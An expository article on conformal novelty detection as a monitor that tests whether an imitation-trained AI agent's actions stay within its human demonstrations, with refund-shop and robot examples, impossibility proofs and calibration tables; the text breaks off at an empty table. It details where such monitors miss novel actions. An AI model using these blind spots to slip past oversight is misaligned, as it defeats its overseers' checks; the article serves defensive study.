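# Conformal novelty detection as a guarantee that an AI agent stays within its human demonstrations

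## Conformal novelty tests and the question they are asked to settle

Conformal novelty detection is a statistical method for deciding whether a new observation looks unusual compared with earlier ones. The user supplies a rule that scores how odd an observation is. The method ranks the new score among the scores of examples known to be normal, and raises an alarm if the rank is extreme. Unlike most outlier detectors, it guarantees a limit on false alarms. If the new observation comes from the same source as the normal examples, the chance of an alarm is at most a level the user picks in advance. This holds for any source and any scoring rule, even a poor one.

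The method can be applied to AI agents that learn by imitating people. Recordings of the people serve as the normal examples, and each action the agent proposes is tested before it takes effect. What the test compares determines how far a pass can certify that the agent has stayed within what its human teachers could do.

Suppose an online shop uses a software agent to handle refund requests. The shop trained it on several thousand tickets settled by human clerks, each containing the customer's complaint, their order history and the clerk's response. The agent now proposes to refund £400 to a customer whose £30 phone case arrived cracked. Clerks often refunded £400, mostly for returned televisions, but nobody at the shop remembers a refund quite like this one.

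Each settled ticket is a *demonstration*, a recorded example of a human doing the task. Here a demonstration is one action in its context, but for a robot it may be a whole trajectory. The recordings come from a probability distribution over which tickets arrive and how clerks respond to them. The *support* of that distribution is the smallest closed set containing all of its probability or, loosely, everything the clerks could do. A *nonconformity score* is a number given to each example, higher when the example looks less like the demonstrations. The *calibration set* consists of the demonstrations that the shop keeps out of training and uses to set the alarm threshold.

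The most important remaining term is *exchangeable*. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so any order is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a fixed pool are too, even though they depend on one another.

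### The split-conformal test

The simplest version of the test splits the demonstrations in two, and runs as follows.

1. Divide the demonstrations at random into a training part and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Fit the score on the training part only. For the refund agent, a natural score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model of the clerks gives to an action in its context.
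3. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the calibration examples.
4. Compute the score $S_{n+1}$ of the proposed action and its conformal p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Raise an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the shop will tolerate.

To see why the false-alarm rate holds, suppose the new example really is a demonstration: a clerk produced it, on a ticket like the others. The shop fitted the score on separate data, so the $n+1$ scores inherit the exchangeability of the $n+1$ examples. Let $k$ be the largest whole number not above $\alpha(n+1)$. An alarm means that at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, counting $S_{n+1}$ itself, are at least as high as $S_{n+1}$. Call any position in the list extreme if its score fits that description. There can be no more than $k$ extreme positions. (Take the extreme position with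 the lowest score. All the other extreme positions score at least as high, and by definition at most $k$ positions do.) Since every order is equally likely, the new example is no likelier than any other to sit in an extreme position, and therefore

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) therefore concludes that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate with a particular set can exceed the guaranteed level.

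Suppose the shop has nine calibration demonstrations, with scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.3, 2.9 and 4.6, and has chosen $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Score of the new action | Calibration scores at least as high | p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 | 0.6 | no alarm |
| 3.1 | 1 | 0.2 | no alarm |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | alarm |
| 50.0 | 0 | 0.1 | alarm |

The p-value depends only on the score's rank among the calibration scores, so a score of 50 gives the same p-value as a score of 5. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, here 0.1, so a shop with nine calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$ would never get an alarm. It needs at least 19 examples for that level and at least 999 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

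The added 1 in the formula keeps the p-value above zero. Without it, the top two alarms in the table would have $p = 0/9 = 0$ and would go off at any threshold. A genuine demonstration scores above all nine calibration scores one time in ten, so a shop that asked for a false alarm rate of one in a million would get one in ten.

A p-value of 0.2 means that a genuine demonstration would reach a rank at least as extreme as this action's at most 20% of the time, not that there is a 20% chance that a clerk would have taken the action. Calculating the probability that this particular action is human-like would also require knowing how often the agent proposes actions that are not.

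### What an alarm is evidence against

An alarm is evidence against the exchangeability of the whole list. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, set up conformal methods as a permutation test whose null hypothesis covers all $n+1$ examples jointly. Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. The clerks' tickets may date from June while the agent works in December, or the shop may route easy tickets to the agent and keep the disputes for its staff. In either case, an agent that did exactly what a clerk would have done on every ticket would still produce examples that are not exchangeable with the calibration set, and the bound of $\alpha$ would no longer apply.

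Order in time causes a similar problem. Barber's tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives a dependent time series as the standard example of data that are not exchangeable, even when the series is stationary. Agents that act over many steps generate such series. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the states and actions within one robot trajectory are not independent and identically distributed, so the basic guarantee does not carry over to a test repeated at each time step. Counting each whole trajectory as one example restores the ranking argument, provided that the trajectories are exchangeable.

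Another problem is that the theorem covers a new *human* action, while the shop wants to check the agent's. An imitator is almost never a perfect copy, so for most agents the null hypothesis is false, if only slightly. The level $\alpha$ is the rate at which a clerk would set off alarms, so it does not predict how often the agent will.

### Same distribution, same support, safe

People who say that an action is "like the demonstrations" may mean that it comes from the demonstration distribution, that it lies in that distribution's support, or that it is safe because competent humans do such things. The test addresses the first of these claims. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) define an outlier as a point that was not drawn from the reference distribution, and their null hypothesis does not refer to the support.

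A claim about the distribution of actions concerns the process that produces them, and a single action is weak evidence about that process. For example, an agent might refund £20 whatever the complaint. If clerks occasionally refund £20 for every sort of complaint, each of the agent's actions lies in the support of the clerks' distribution. The agent's overall behaviour is still very different from theirs, but a score that depends only on the amount may never trigger an alarm.

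The test can flag an action inside the support and miss one outside it. When there are no ties and $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number, a fraction $\alpha$ of genuine demonstrations set off the alarm, and all of these lie inside the support (with probability one). An alarm therefore doesn't show that an action is outside the support. Now suppose that a quirk in the approval rules means no clerk ever refunds between £500 and £600, and that the score is the distance from the average refund of £120. If the agent proposes £550, the refund is outside the support, but as long as more than 5% of the calibration refunds exceed £600, the p-value is above 0.05 and the payment goes through.

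The false-alarm theorem also does not show whether an action is safe. Clerks make mistakes, and some of the demonstrations will be payments to fraudsters, so an action can be entirely typical and still harmful. An action can also be new and harmless, as may be the case when an agent answers a Welsh-speaking customer in Welsh. Laxhammar and Falkman, who brought these methods to ship surveillance, were careful on this point. Their 2012 paper, *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, says that unexpected stops or departures from standard routes *may* indicate smuggling, piracy or an impending collision. Determining whether unusual ships are in fact dangerous requires evidence about shipping, which the theorem does not provide.

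Typical actions can also become unsafe at scale. A clerk who settles forty tickets a day can afford to be generous on a doubtful one, but an agent that is just as generous while settling ten thousand might cost the shop a great deal. No clerk would need to find any of its individual actions odd for this to happen.

### False alarms and misses

The bound on $\alpha$ limits how often a genuine demonstration triggers an alarm. It does not limit the miss rate, the probability that an action that should trigger an alarm goes through.

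A conformal test can be valid even when its score is useless. Suppose every example gets the score 7. Every calibration score then equals the new one, so $p$ is always 1 and the test never raises an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee holds, but the miss rate is 100%. A test that gives each example a random score is also valid, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ it raises an alarm on about 5% of human actions and about 5% of everything else.

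Real scores fail less completely, but for the same reason. Laxhammar and Falkman describe a ship whose overall route matches normal traffic but whose opening stretch deviates sharply from nearby tracks. A score that compares whole trajectories averages out this deviation. They proposed a score that compares the worst stretch of the trajectory with the local density of traffic, and left the conformal part of the detector unchanged. In the refund case, a score that depends only on the amount and the complaint will miss a £30 refund sent to the wrong bank account, however much calibration data is added.

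With a good score, the results can be excellent. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran a standard outlier detector called an isolation forest on a public dataset of space shuttle readings, with 1,000 calibration examples, and it caught 99% of the anomalies. They could compute that figure because the anomalies in the dataset are labelled. The shop has no labelled sample of the strange things its agent will do next year, so it can't compute the same figure for its agent, and the 99% applies only to that detector on the shuttle readings.

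The absence of an alarm doesn't show the shop that an action is like a clerk's without a separate argument about the test's power (one minus the miss rate, against some stated kind of novelty). Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are just like a clerk's and 100 are novel in a way the shop cares about. At $\alpha = 0.05$, about 855 of the 900 pass. If the score catches 90 of the novel actions, 865 actions pass in total and 10 of them, a little over 1%, are novel. If the score can't distinguish novel actions from ordinary ones and catches only 5, then 950 pass and 95 of them are novel, which is 10%, the same share as before testing. The calibration set and the guarantee could be identical in the two cases.

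A clerk-like agent handling 2,000 tickets a day would also raise up to a hundred false alarms daily at the 5% level, enough to wear down whoever reviews them. Statisticians often control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values even though they share a calibration set. This makes the alarms more trustworthy on average, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the actions that passed.

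### Rare overall and rare in context

The choice of score partly determines which question the test answers, as the £400 refund for a phone case shows. That amount is ordinary among all refunds but bizarre among refunds for £30 items. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, call a case like this a conditional novelty, because the oddity lies in the relation between variables. Their examples include a transaction that is common in general but highly unusual for a particular group of users, and bicycle rental, where demand peaks around 8:00 and 18:00, so whether a count is strange depends on the hour. Conversely, a £2,000 refund for a returned piano is rare overall but unremarkable in context, and a score based on the amount alone would flag it.

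For an agent, the conditional question is usually the one that matters, because whether an action is sensible depends on the situation. Part of the remedy is to score the action given its context, as the probability model in step 2 does. The p-value formula stays the same, but the guarantee is still an average, now over contexts as well. If 90% of tickets are routine and 10% are disputes, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 1% on routine tickets and 41% on disputes.

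*Localized* conformal p-values reduce this unevenness by giving more weight to calibration examples whose context resembles the new one, but this makes the effective sample smaller. If only thirty past tickets resemble the phone-case complaint, the shop is in effect calibrating on thirty examples, and Wu and colleagues note that with little calibration data the localized version can do worse than the plain one. Their own method partly makes up for the smaller sample by also using the incoming test examples, with a correction for the novelties among them. Its proof of false-discovery control assumes that contexts have the same distribution in testing as in calibration, although they report that it tolerates some departures in practice. An agent's own decisions can undermine this assumption in particular, because the complaints change once customers hear that refunds are generous.

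### From tolerance regions to anomaly detectors

The idea of ranking a new value among old ones to get a guarantee that holds for any distribution dates from the 1940s. Bates and colleagues connect their tests to the *tolerance regions* of Wilks, Wald and Tukey, which contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. For example, the largest of 21 independent measurements from any continuous population lies above at least 80% of that population with probability better than 99%, because the chance that all 21 fall in the lower 80% is $0.8^{21}$, or about 0.009. Tibshirani and colleagues date the first such work to Wilks in 1941, and credit Cox in 1975 with the general correspondence between hypothesis tests and sets of predicted values.

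Conformal prediction began with Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. In a 1998 paper, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik attached a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a type of classifier. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer laid out the framework in a 2005 book. The original procedure recomputed every score for each new example. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the faster split version in 2002, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

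*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) records that Vovk and colleagues had an anomaly detector of this type by 2003. The name "conformal anomaly detection" came from maritime surveillance, where Laxhammar and Falkman applied the method to ships in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). Their detector compared each new track with all the earlier ones, and over time its rate of false alarms on independent normal tracks would settle near the chosen threshold. Since no operator could check every ship, they suggested that a person review only the alarms and that every track not confirmed as anomalous be added to the normal examples. Any anomaly the detector missed would therefore count as normal in later comparisons. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026)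 uses the split version in work on agents built on large language models.

Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, proposed estimating a distribution's support from data and treating anything outside the estimate as abnormal. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, sought a region that a draw from the distribution falls outside with a probability fixed in advance. Such a region is designed to exclude part of the support, as is a conformal threshold.

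## Why membership in the support cannot be certified without assumptions

The refund shop might want something stricter than a conformal threshold, such as a test that almost never flags anything a clerk could do, however rare, or a certificate that a proposed action lies inside the clerks' support. Neither is possible unless the shop already knows something about the clerks' distribution. The two derivations below show why by comparing the true distribution with a slightly altered one that would nearly always have produced the same demonstrations.

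### Derivation (a): adding a rare action

Suppose a test takes $n$ independent demonstrations and a candidate $x$ (an action with its context), and flags $x$ if it seems to lie outside the support of the demonstration distribution. We require the test to flag each point of the support with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution.

Let $P$ be the clerks' distribution and let $x$ lie outside its support. Define a second distribution

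$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_x,$$

which behaves like $P$ except that, with probability $\varepsilon$, it produces exactly $x$. A single point that carries positive probability, as $x$ does under $Q$, is an *atom*. Since $x$ is in the support of $Q$, the test may flag it with probability at most $\alpha$ when the demonstrations come from $Q$. But with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ none of the $n$ demonstrations comes from the added atom, and the sample then has the same distribution as a sample from $P$. Therefore

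$$\alpha \;\ge\; P_Q(\text{flag } x) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n\,P_P(\text{flag } x).$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives $P_P(\text{flag } x) \le \alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.05$, the test flags at most 5% of the time an action that no clerk would ever take, which is no better than ignoring the data and flagging 5% of actions at random.

Perhaps no clerk at the shop would ever refund £400 for a £30 phone case, or perhaps one ticket in a million ends that way because the case caught fire and destroyed the phone. With 5,000 demonstrations, the two possibilities produce identical records more than 99% of the time. Collecting more tickets doesn't help, because the same argument works for every $n$ with a smaller $\varepsilon$. Ruling out atoms doesn't help either, because one can spread the extra probability over a tiny ball around $x$ and reach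 the same inequality. A lower bound on the probability of each part of the support would help.

### Derivation (b): removing a small ball

Suppose a procedure sometimes certifies that $x$ is inside the support, and we require that it do so with probability at most $d$ whenever $x$ is outside.

Let $x$ lie in the support of $P$, and suppose $P$ has no atom at $x$. Draw a small open ball around $x$, and let $\eta$ be the probability that $P$ gives to the ball. Let $Q$ be the distribution of a draw from $P$ given that it misses the ball. Under $Q$ the point $x$ is outside the support, so the procedure certifies it with probability at most $d$. A sample of $n$ draws from $P$ misses the ball entirely with probability $(1-\eta)^n$, and then it has the same distribution as a sample from $Q$. So

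$$P_P(\text{certify } x) \;\le\; (1-\eta)^n d + 1-(1-\eta)^n \;\le\; d + n\eta.$$

As the ball shrinks, $\eta$ goes to zero, so $P_P(\text{certify } x) \le d$. If the shop tolerates one wrong certificate in a hundred, even an ordinary action gets a certificate at most one time in a hundred.

For example, suppose a robot learns to pour tea from 5,000 recorded pours and proposes a wrist angle of 41.3 degrees, in the middle of the human range. The altered distribution leaves out a band around that angle so narrow that only one human pour in ten million would land in it. Nobody believes that human wrists skip such a band, but any useful certificate would depend on that assumption about human movement.

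The derivation also shows why the absence of a flag from a conformal test doesn't certify that an angle is in the support. The test almost never flags a typical angle, and it would flag that angle just as rarely if it were missing from the support. A certificate based on the absence of a flag would then be wrong nearly every time.

Arguments of this kind go back at least to the 1950s. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites Bahadur and Savage (1956) and Donoho (1988) for the point that many features of a distribution are impossible to estimate without assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues use a bound that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. Under this bound, a valid test's power is at most $\alpha$ plus the *total variation distance* between the null and alternative hypotheses, which is the largest difference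 between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In derivation (a), that distance is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which can be arbitrarily small.

### How the conformal test escapes derivation (a)

The conformal test can catch actions outside the support because its guarantee is weaker than the one in derivation (a). It limits the false-alarm rate averaged over all demonstrations, not the rate at each point. Under $Q$, the added action $x$ makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrations, so flagging it every time adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the average. A test can therefore always flag the £400 refund and still keep its overall false-alarm rate below 5%, even though it will then flag a clerk who correctly gives that refund after a fire.

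A large group can also have a high false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example where the rate for disputes was 41%. A shop might therefore want to hold false alarms to 5% for each complaint separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if no single context has positive probability, any method with this guarantee for all distributions must let every response through with probability at least 95% in every context. Such a method would let through a £10,000 refund for a cracked phone case at least 95% of the time.

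Barber and colleagues asked whether a test could at least limit the false-alarm rate in every group above a certain size. Suppose the shop wants a rate of at most 5% in any group containing at least a tenth of its tickets. It can run the ordinary test at 0.5%, because even if all the false alarms fell in one such group, the rate there would be at most 5%. This makes the test much less sensitive, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. A more sensitive test may be possible if the shop commits in advance to a simple family of groups, such as groups of tickets that closely resemble one another.

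### Exact repeats

Derivation (b) assumed that $x$ had probability zero. Many agents, however, choose from a menu, so individual actions have positive probability. If a clerk has already taken exactly the same action in the same context, the action is in the support, because independent draws fall outside the support with probability zero. A rule that certifies only exact repeats therefore makes no errors, whatever the distribution.

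The rule can certify common actions more often than rare ones. A pair of context and action with probability $p$ appears among $n$ demonstrations with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For 5,000 tickets, that is 99.3% for a pair that clerks produce once in a thousand tickets and 0.5% for one they produce once in a million. No error-free certificate can do better, because the inequality in derivation (b) gives exactly this limit when $d = 0$ and there is an atom of size $p$ at $x$.

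The context has to match too, which is a serious restriction because customers write their complaints in free text and no two are the same. If the shop reduced each ticket to a product category, a price band and a reason code, repeats would become common. But the certificate would then show only that some clerk once gave a full refund for a damaged phone accessory, and would not account for this customer having reported nine damaged cases since March.

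Even with coarse codes, clerks will keep doing new things. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) adapts the Good–Turing estimator to conformal p-values. The estimator uses the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. If 600 of the 5,000 coded tickets have a code that appears only once, about 12% of the clerks' next actions will be new, and the repeat rule won't cover them.

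Discreteness also stops helping when there are too many possible values. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that a discrete distribution behaves much like one without atoms when its effective number of values is far above $n^2$, because a sample then rarely contains the same value twice. For 5,000 tickets, $n^2$ is 25 million. The repeat rule rarely finds a match even with far fewer possible values, because it needs a match for one particular new ticket. With a million equally likely pairs, only 0.5% of new human actions would repeat an old one.

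### Novelties from an unknown source

Averaging makes the false-alarm guarantee possible, so the shop could try it for detection too. Instead of trying to catch every novel action, it would ask only for a low average error over the mixture of ordinary and novel actions it will meet. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *out-of-distribution detection*. The learner sees only ordinary examples and must later separate them from examples of an unknown second distribution.

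In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the problem learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable at a rate that holds for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions under consideration. If every pair is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any nontrivial class of detection rules. This is because both distributions may produce the same action, and the right answer then depends on how common novelties are, which cannot be learned from the ordinary examples.

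Requiring the two supports to be disjoint removes this difficulty but doesn't make the problem learnable. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for classes with finite *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can divide in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification, but not here if the class contains rules that accept arbitrarily many points and every point is flagged by at least one rule. They prove a similar result for scores without a threshold, judged by how often the scores rank an ordinary example above a novel one, so the impossibility for thresholded rules isn't due to a bad choice of threshold.

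Their positive results depend on restrictive conditions. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the supports are disjoint, the problem is learnable, provided the class contains almost every conceivable rule. Some sufficiently large fully connected neural network works if and only if the set of inputs is finite. Another theorem covers an even mixture of ordinary and novel examples whose density stays between fixed limits $1/b$ and $b$, and requires that some rule in a suitably limited class makes no errors. The lower limit supplies the floor missing from derivation (a), and the upper limit prevents novelties from concentrating in a tiny gap like the one in derivation (b).

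### Assumptions that make detection possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) drop the limits on the class of rules and let the learner decide when to stop collecting data. Even so, every learner has an expected error of at least $\pi(1-\pi)$ on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports, where $\pi$ is the fraction of test examples that are novel. If 10% are novel, this lower bound is 9%, barely below the 10% error of accepting everything.

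The proof extends derivation (b) from one point to an interval. It starts with demonstrations spread evenly between 0 and 1, cuts out a tiny interval, moves its probability to a distant point, and makes every novelty a single value $y$ inside the gap. The learner can almost never tell the altered demonstrations from the original ones, so if its error is at most $\lambda$ on every such pair, it accepts $y$ with probability at most about $\lambda/\pi$ in either case. Since $y$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner must reject at least a fraction $1-\lambda/\pi$ of ordinary examples. This gives $\lambda \ge (1-\pi)(1-\lambda/\pi)$, which rearranges to $\lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi)$.

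Further assumptions can make the problem learnable in one of two senses. In the stronger sense, called *uniform*, a single number of demonstrations suffices for every distribution that satisfies the assumption, so a shop could plan how many to collect. In the *non-uniform* sense, the learner always finishes and reaches the desired accuracy, but no number fixed in advance is enough for every such distribution.

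| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the demonstrations' support has a known maximum diameter |
| The supports are disjoint, and either the demonstrations or the novelties have a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the demonstrations' support has a known maximum diameter |
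| The supports are disjoint, and the demonstrations' support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The supports are disjoint, the demonstrations' support is convex, and the demonstrations have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

A known separation distance $\tau$ helps because everything within $\tau$ of a demonstration must be ordinary. The learner accepts the union of balls of radius $\tau$ around the demonstrations, a set that Devroye and Wise had used to estimate supports. For the uniform result, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into small cubes and collect enough data to hit every cube that matters. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. If the diameter is ten times $\tau$ and the shop wants at most 5% error with 95% confidence, then by their argument about 155,000 demonstrations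 are enough in two dimensions, and about 700 trillion are enough in seven, the number of joints in many robot arms. Real data may need far fewer.

Smoothness here means Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density can change with distance. If the novelties have a smooth density and their support excludes the demonstrations, that density is zero at each demonstration and must stay low nearby. The learner can then accept small balls around the demonstrations at little risk. If instead the demonstrations have a smooth density, that density must be low near any novelty, and the learner accepts only regions where demonstrations are plentiful.

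Convexity means that every point on the line between two possible actions is also possible, so the learner can accept the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex set that contains them. But the hull can leave out most of what people do if most of the probability lies on a curved edge of the set of possible actions. Suppose people usually work a robot arm at full stretch, so that its recorded positions lie on part of a sphere. The hull of any finite number of these positions contains almost none of the other full-stretch positions. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge of a convex set has no volume and so would have no probability.

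### Accepting only what cannot be novel

The learners for separated and convex supports are versions of one procedure, which Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. Given the demonstrations $S$, list every pair of distributions that satisfies the assumptions and could have produced $S$. Accept an action only if it lies outside the support of the novelties in every pair on the list:

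$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \,:\, S \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{in}})} \mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{out}})^c.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the distributions of ordinary and novel examples in the pair $D$, and the superscript $c$ denotes the complement. If the assumptions are true, the procedure never accepts a novelty. It may reject many ordinary actions, and the assumptions determine how quickly that number falls as demonstrations accumulate. If we assume only that the supports are disjoint, any action that is not a demonstration could be a novelty, so the procedure accepts only exact repeats.

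The same idea appears in the theory of learning from positive examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that starts with a list of candidate sets, one of which is the truth, and outputs the intersection of all the candidates that contain the sample. A 1989 result shows that a learner allowed to output such intersections can succeed if and only if the finite intersections of candidates have finite VC dimension. Suppose the clerks' permitted actions are those on one side of an unknown straight line in the plane. Intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of sides, so their VC dimension is infinite. Examples from the permitted side alone are therefore not enough, although examples from both sides would make the permitted set easy to learn.

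Unlimited data doesn't always help either, even when outputs are discrete. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that eventually sees every correct statement and must settle on whether a language model ever produces an incorrect one. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the full set of correct statements from examples, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. One such collection contains every finite set of sentences and the set of all sentences. However many correct sentences the detector has seen, those may be the only correct ones, or every sentence may be correct. If the detector also receives incorrect statements labelled as incorrect, it can succeed for every countable collection.

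### Which assumptions suit human demonstrators

A known maximum size is the easiest assumption to defend. Robot joints have limits, and a shop can cap refunds at the price of the order.

Smoothness is plausible for human movement, because tremor and small variations in timing blur it, but much less plausible for decisions made under rules. If clerks may approve refunds of up to £500 on their own, refunds will pile up at £500 and stop abruptly just above it. Assuming that the novelties are smooth is riskier still, because they come from the agent, and an agent that always gives the same response in the same situation can put all of its probability on one point.

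Convexity fails whenever two good options have a bad one between them. A driver can pass a parked van on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the van.

Whether novel examples are separated from ordinary ones depends on how the shop measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri consider separation a reasonable assumption when the two differ in kind or style, or when a suitably trained neural network represents them far apart. But if the shop compares the text of payment instructions, a refund to a stranger whose account number differs from the right one by a single digit is almost identical to a correct refund.

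The demonstrations cannot show whether such assumptions hold. A narrow spike of probability $\varepsilon$ would violate the smoothness assumption, but with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ the sample would contain no points from it, as in derivation (a). The shop needs some other reason to believe the assumption, such as knowledge of the task or of how clerks work.

Both groups of researchers reply that practical data may be easier than the worst case. Fang and colleagues say that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the ordinary ones. One of their positive results assumes finitely many possible distributions of ordinary examples, which they justify by saying that researchers have finitely many datasets. This assumption is harder to accept for the shop, because a single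 file of tickets is compatible with infinitely many populations of clerks. They also conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and they leave open when detectors can feasibly find novelties that closely resemble ordinary examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because nobody picks the test distributions to defeat the detector. They acknowledge that their theorems don't explain the range of practical successes, and propose studying average cases instead of worst cases. An average-case result would be useful to the shop only if it averaged over novelties that resembled its own agent's mistakes.

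## Choosing the threshold as demonstrations accumulate

The refund shop can't certify that an action lies in the clerks' support, so it must rely on a threshold on the nonconformity score. Its clerks settle more tickets every week, and the shop must decide whether to use the new tickets to move the threshold or to train a better score. Bates and colleagues use the split-conformal test described earlier to detect outliers, and they worked out how it depends on the number of calibration examples $n$.

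### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The level $\alpha$ limits the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, but the shop has only one set and may use it for months. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. The test raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the $k$-th highest calibration score. Suppose that scores vary continuously, so that there are no ties, and for each calibration example let $U_i$ be the share of all human actions that score higher than it does. These shares behave like $n$ independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the $k$-th highest score has the $k$-th smallest share. That share is the false-alarm rate the shop will actually experience. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform draws follows a beta distribution, so

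$$\text{realised false-alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

The mean is $k/(n+1)$, which equals $\alpha$ when $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a hundredfold increase in calibration data has these effects:

| | $n = 99$ | $n = 9{,}999$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 5 | 500 |
| Average false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | 2.0% to 9.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
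| Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | 44% | 49% |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 7.5% | 13% | practically zero |

More calibration data makes any excess over a 5% false-alarm rate small, but it doesn't make the shop less likely to exceed 5%. With 99 calibration tickets, an unlucky shop might have a false-alarm rate of 9%. If it handled 2,000 clerk-like tickets a day, it would get 180 false alarms a day instead of 100 until it recalibrated.

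A stricter threshold $\alpha$ needs more calibration examples $n$, because the spread of the false-alarm rate relative to its mean shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration examples, a 10% threshold is very unlikely to produce a rate above 12%, but a 1% threshold may well produce one above 1.5%.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

If the shop will use only one threshold, it can reduce the risk of a high false-alarm rate by choosing a smaller $k$. To be at least 90% confident that its own false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, a shop with 99 calibration scores must set the threshold at the second highest score instead of the fifth. Its average rate then falls to 2%, and it will miss more novelties. A shop with 9,999 scores uses the 472nd highest instead of the 500th, and its average rate falls only to 4.7%.

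Bates and colleagues extend this protection to all thresholds at once. Their *calibration-conditional* p-values satisfy

$$P\big(\,P(p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\,\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

for human actions. In other words, the p-values are valid at every level for all but a fraction $\delta$ of shops. To construct them, one finds numbers $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the smallest of $n$ uniform draws is at most $b_1$, the second smallest is at most $b_2$, and so on. An ordinary p-value of $i/(n+1)$ then becomes $b_i$.

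With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. Testing at $\alpha = 0.001$ would then require about 4,600 calibration examples, compared with 999 for the ordinary test. The correction is designed to add little to small p-values, because those trigger alarms. A classical bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 0.04.

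The loss of power varies widely. Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-value on public datasets, using an isolation forest for the score and a target false discovery rate of 20%. One test example in ten was an outlier. The last two columns below give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate over different calibration sets, which is roughly what an unlucky user would see.

| Dataset | Outliers caught, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught, calibration-conditional | Unlucky user's false discovery rate, ordinary | Unlucky user's false discovery rate, calibration-conditional |
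|---|---|---|---|---|
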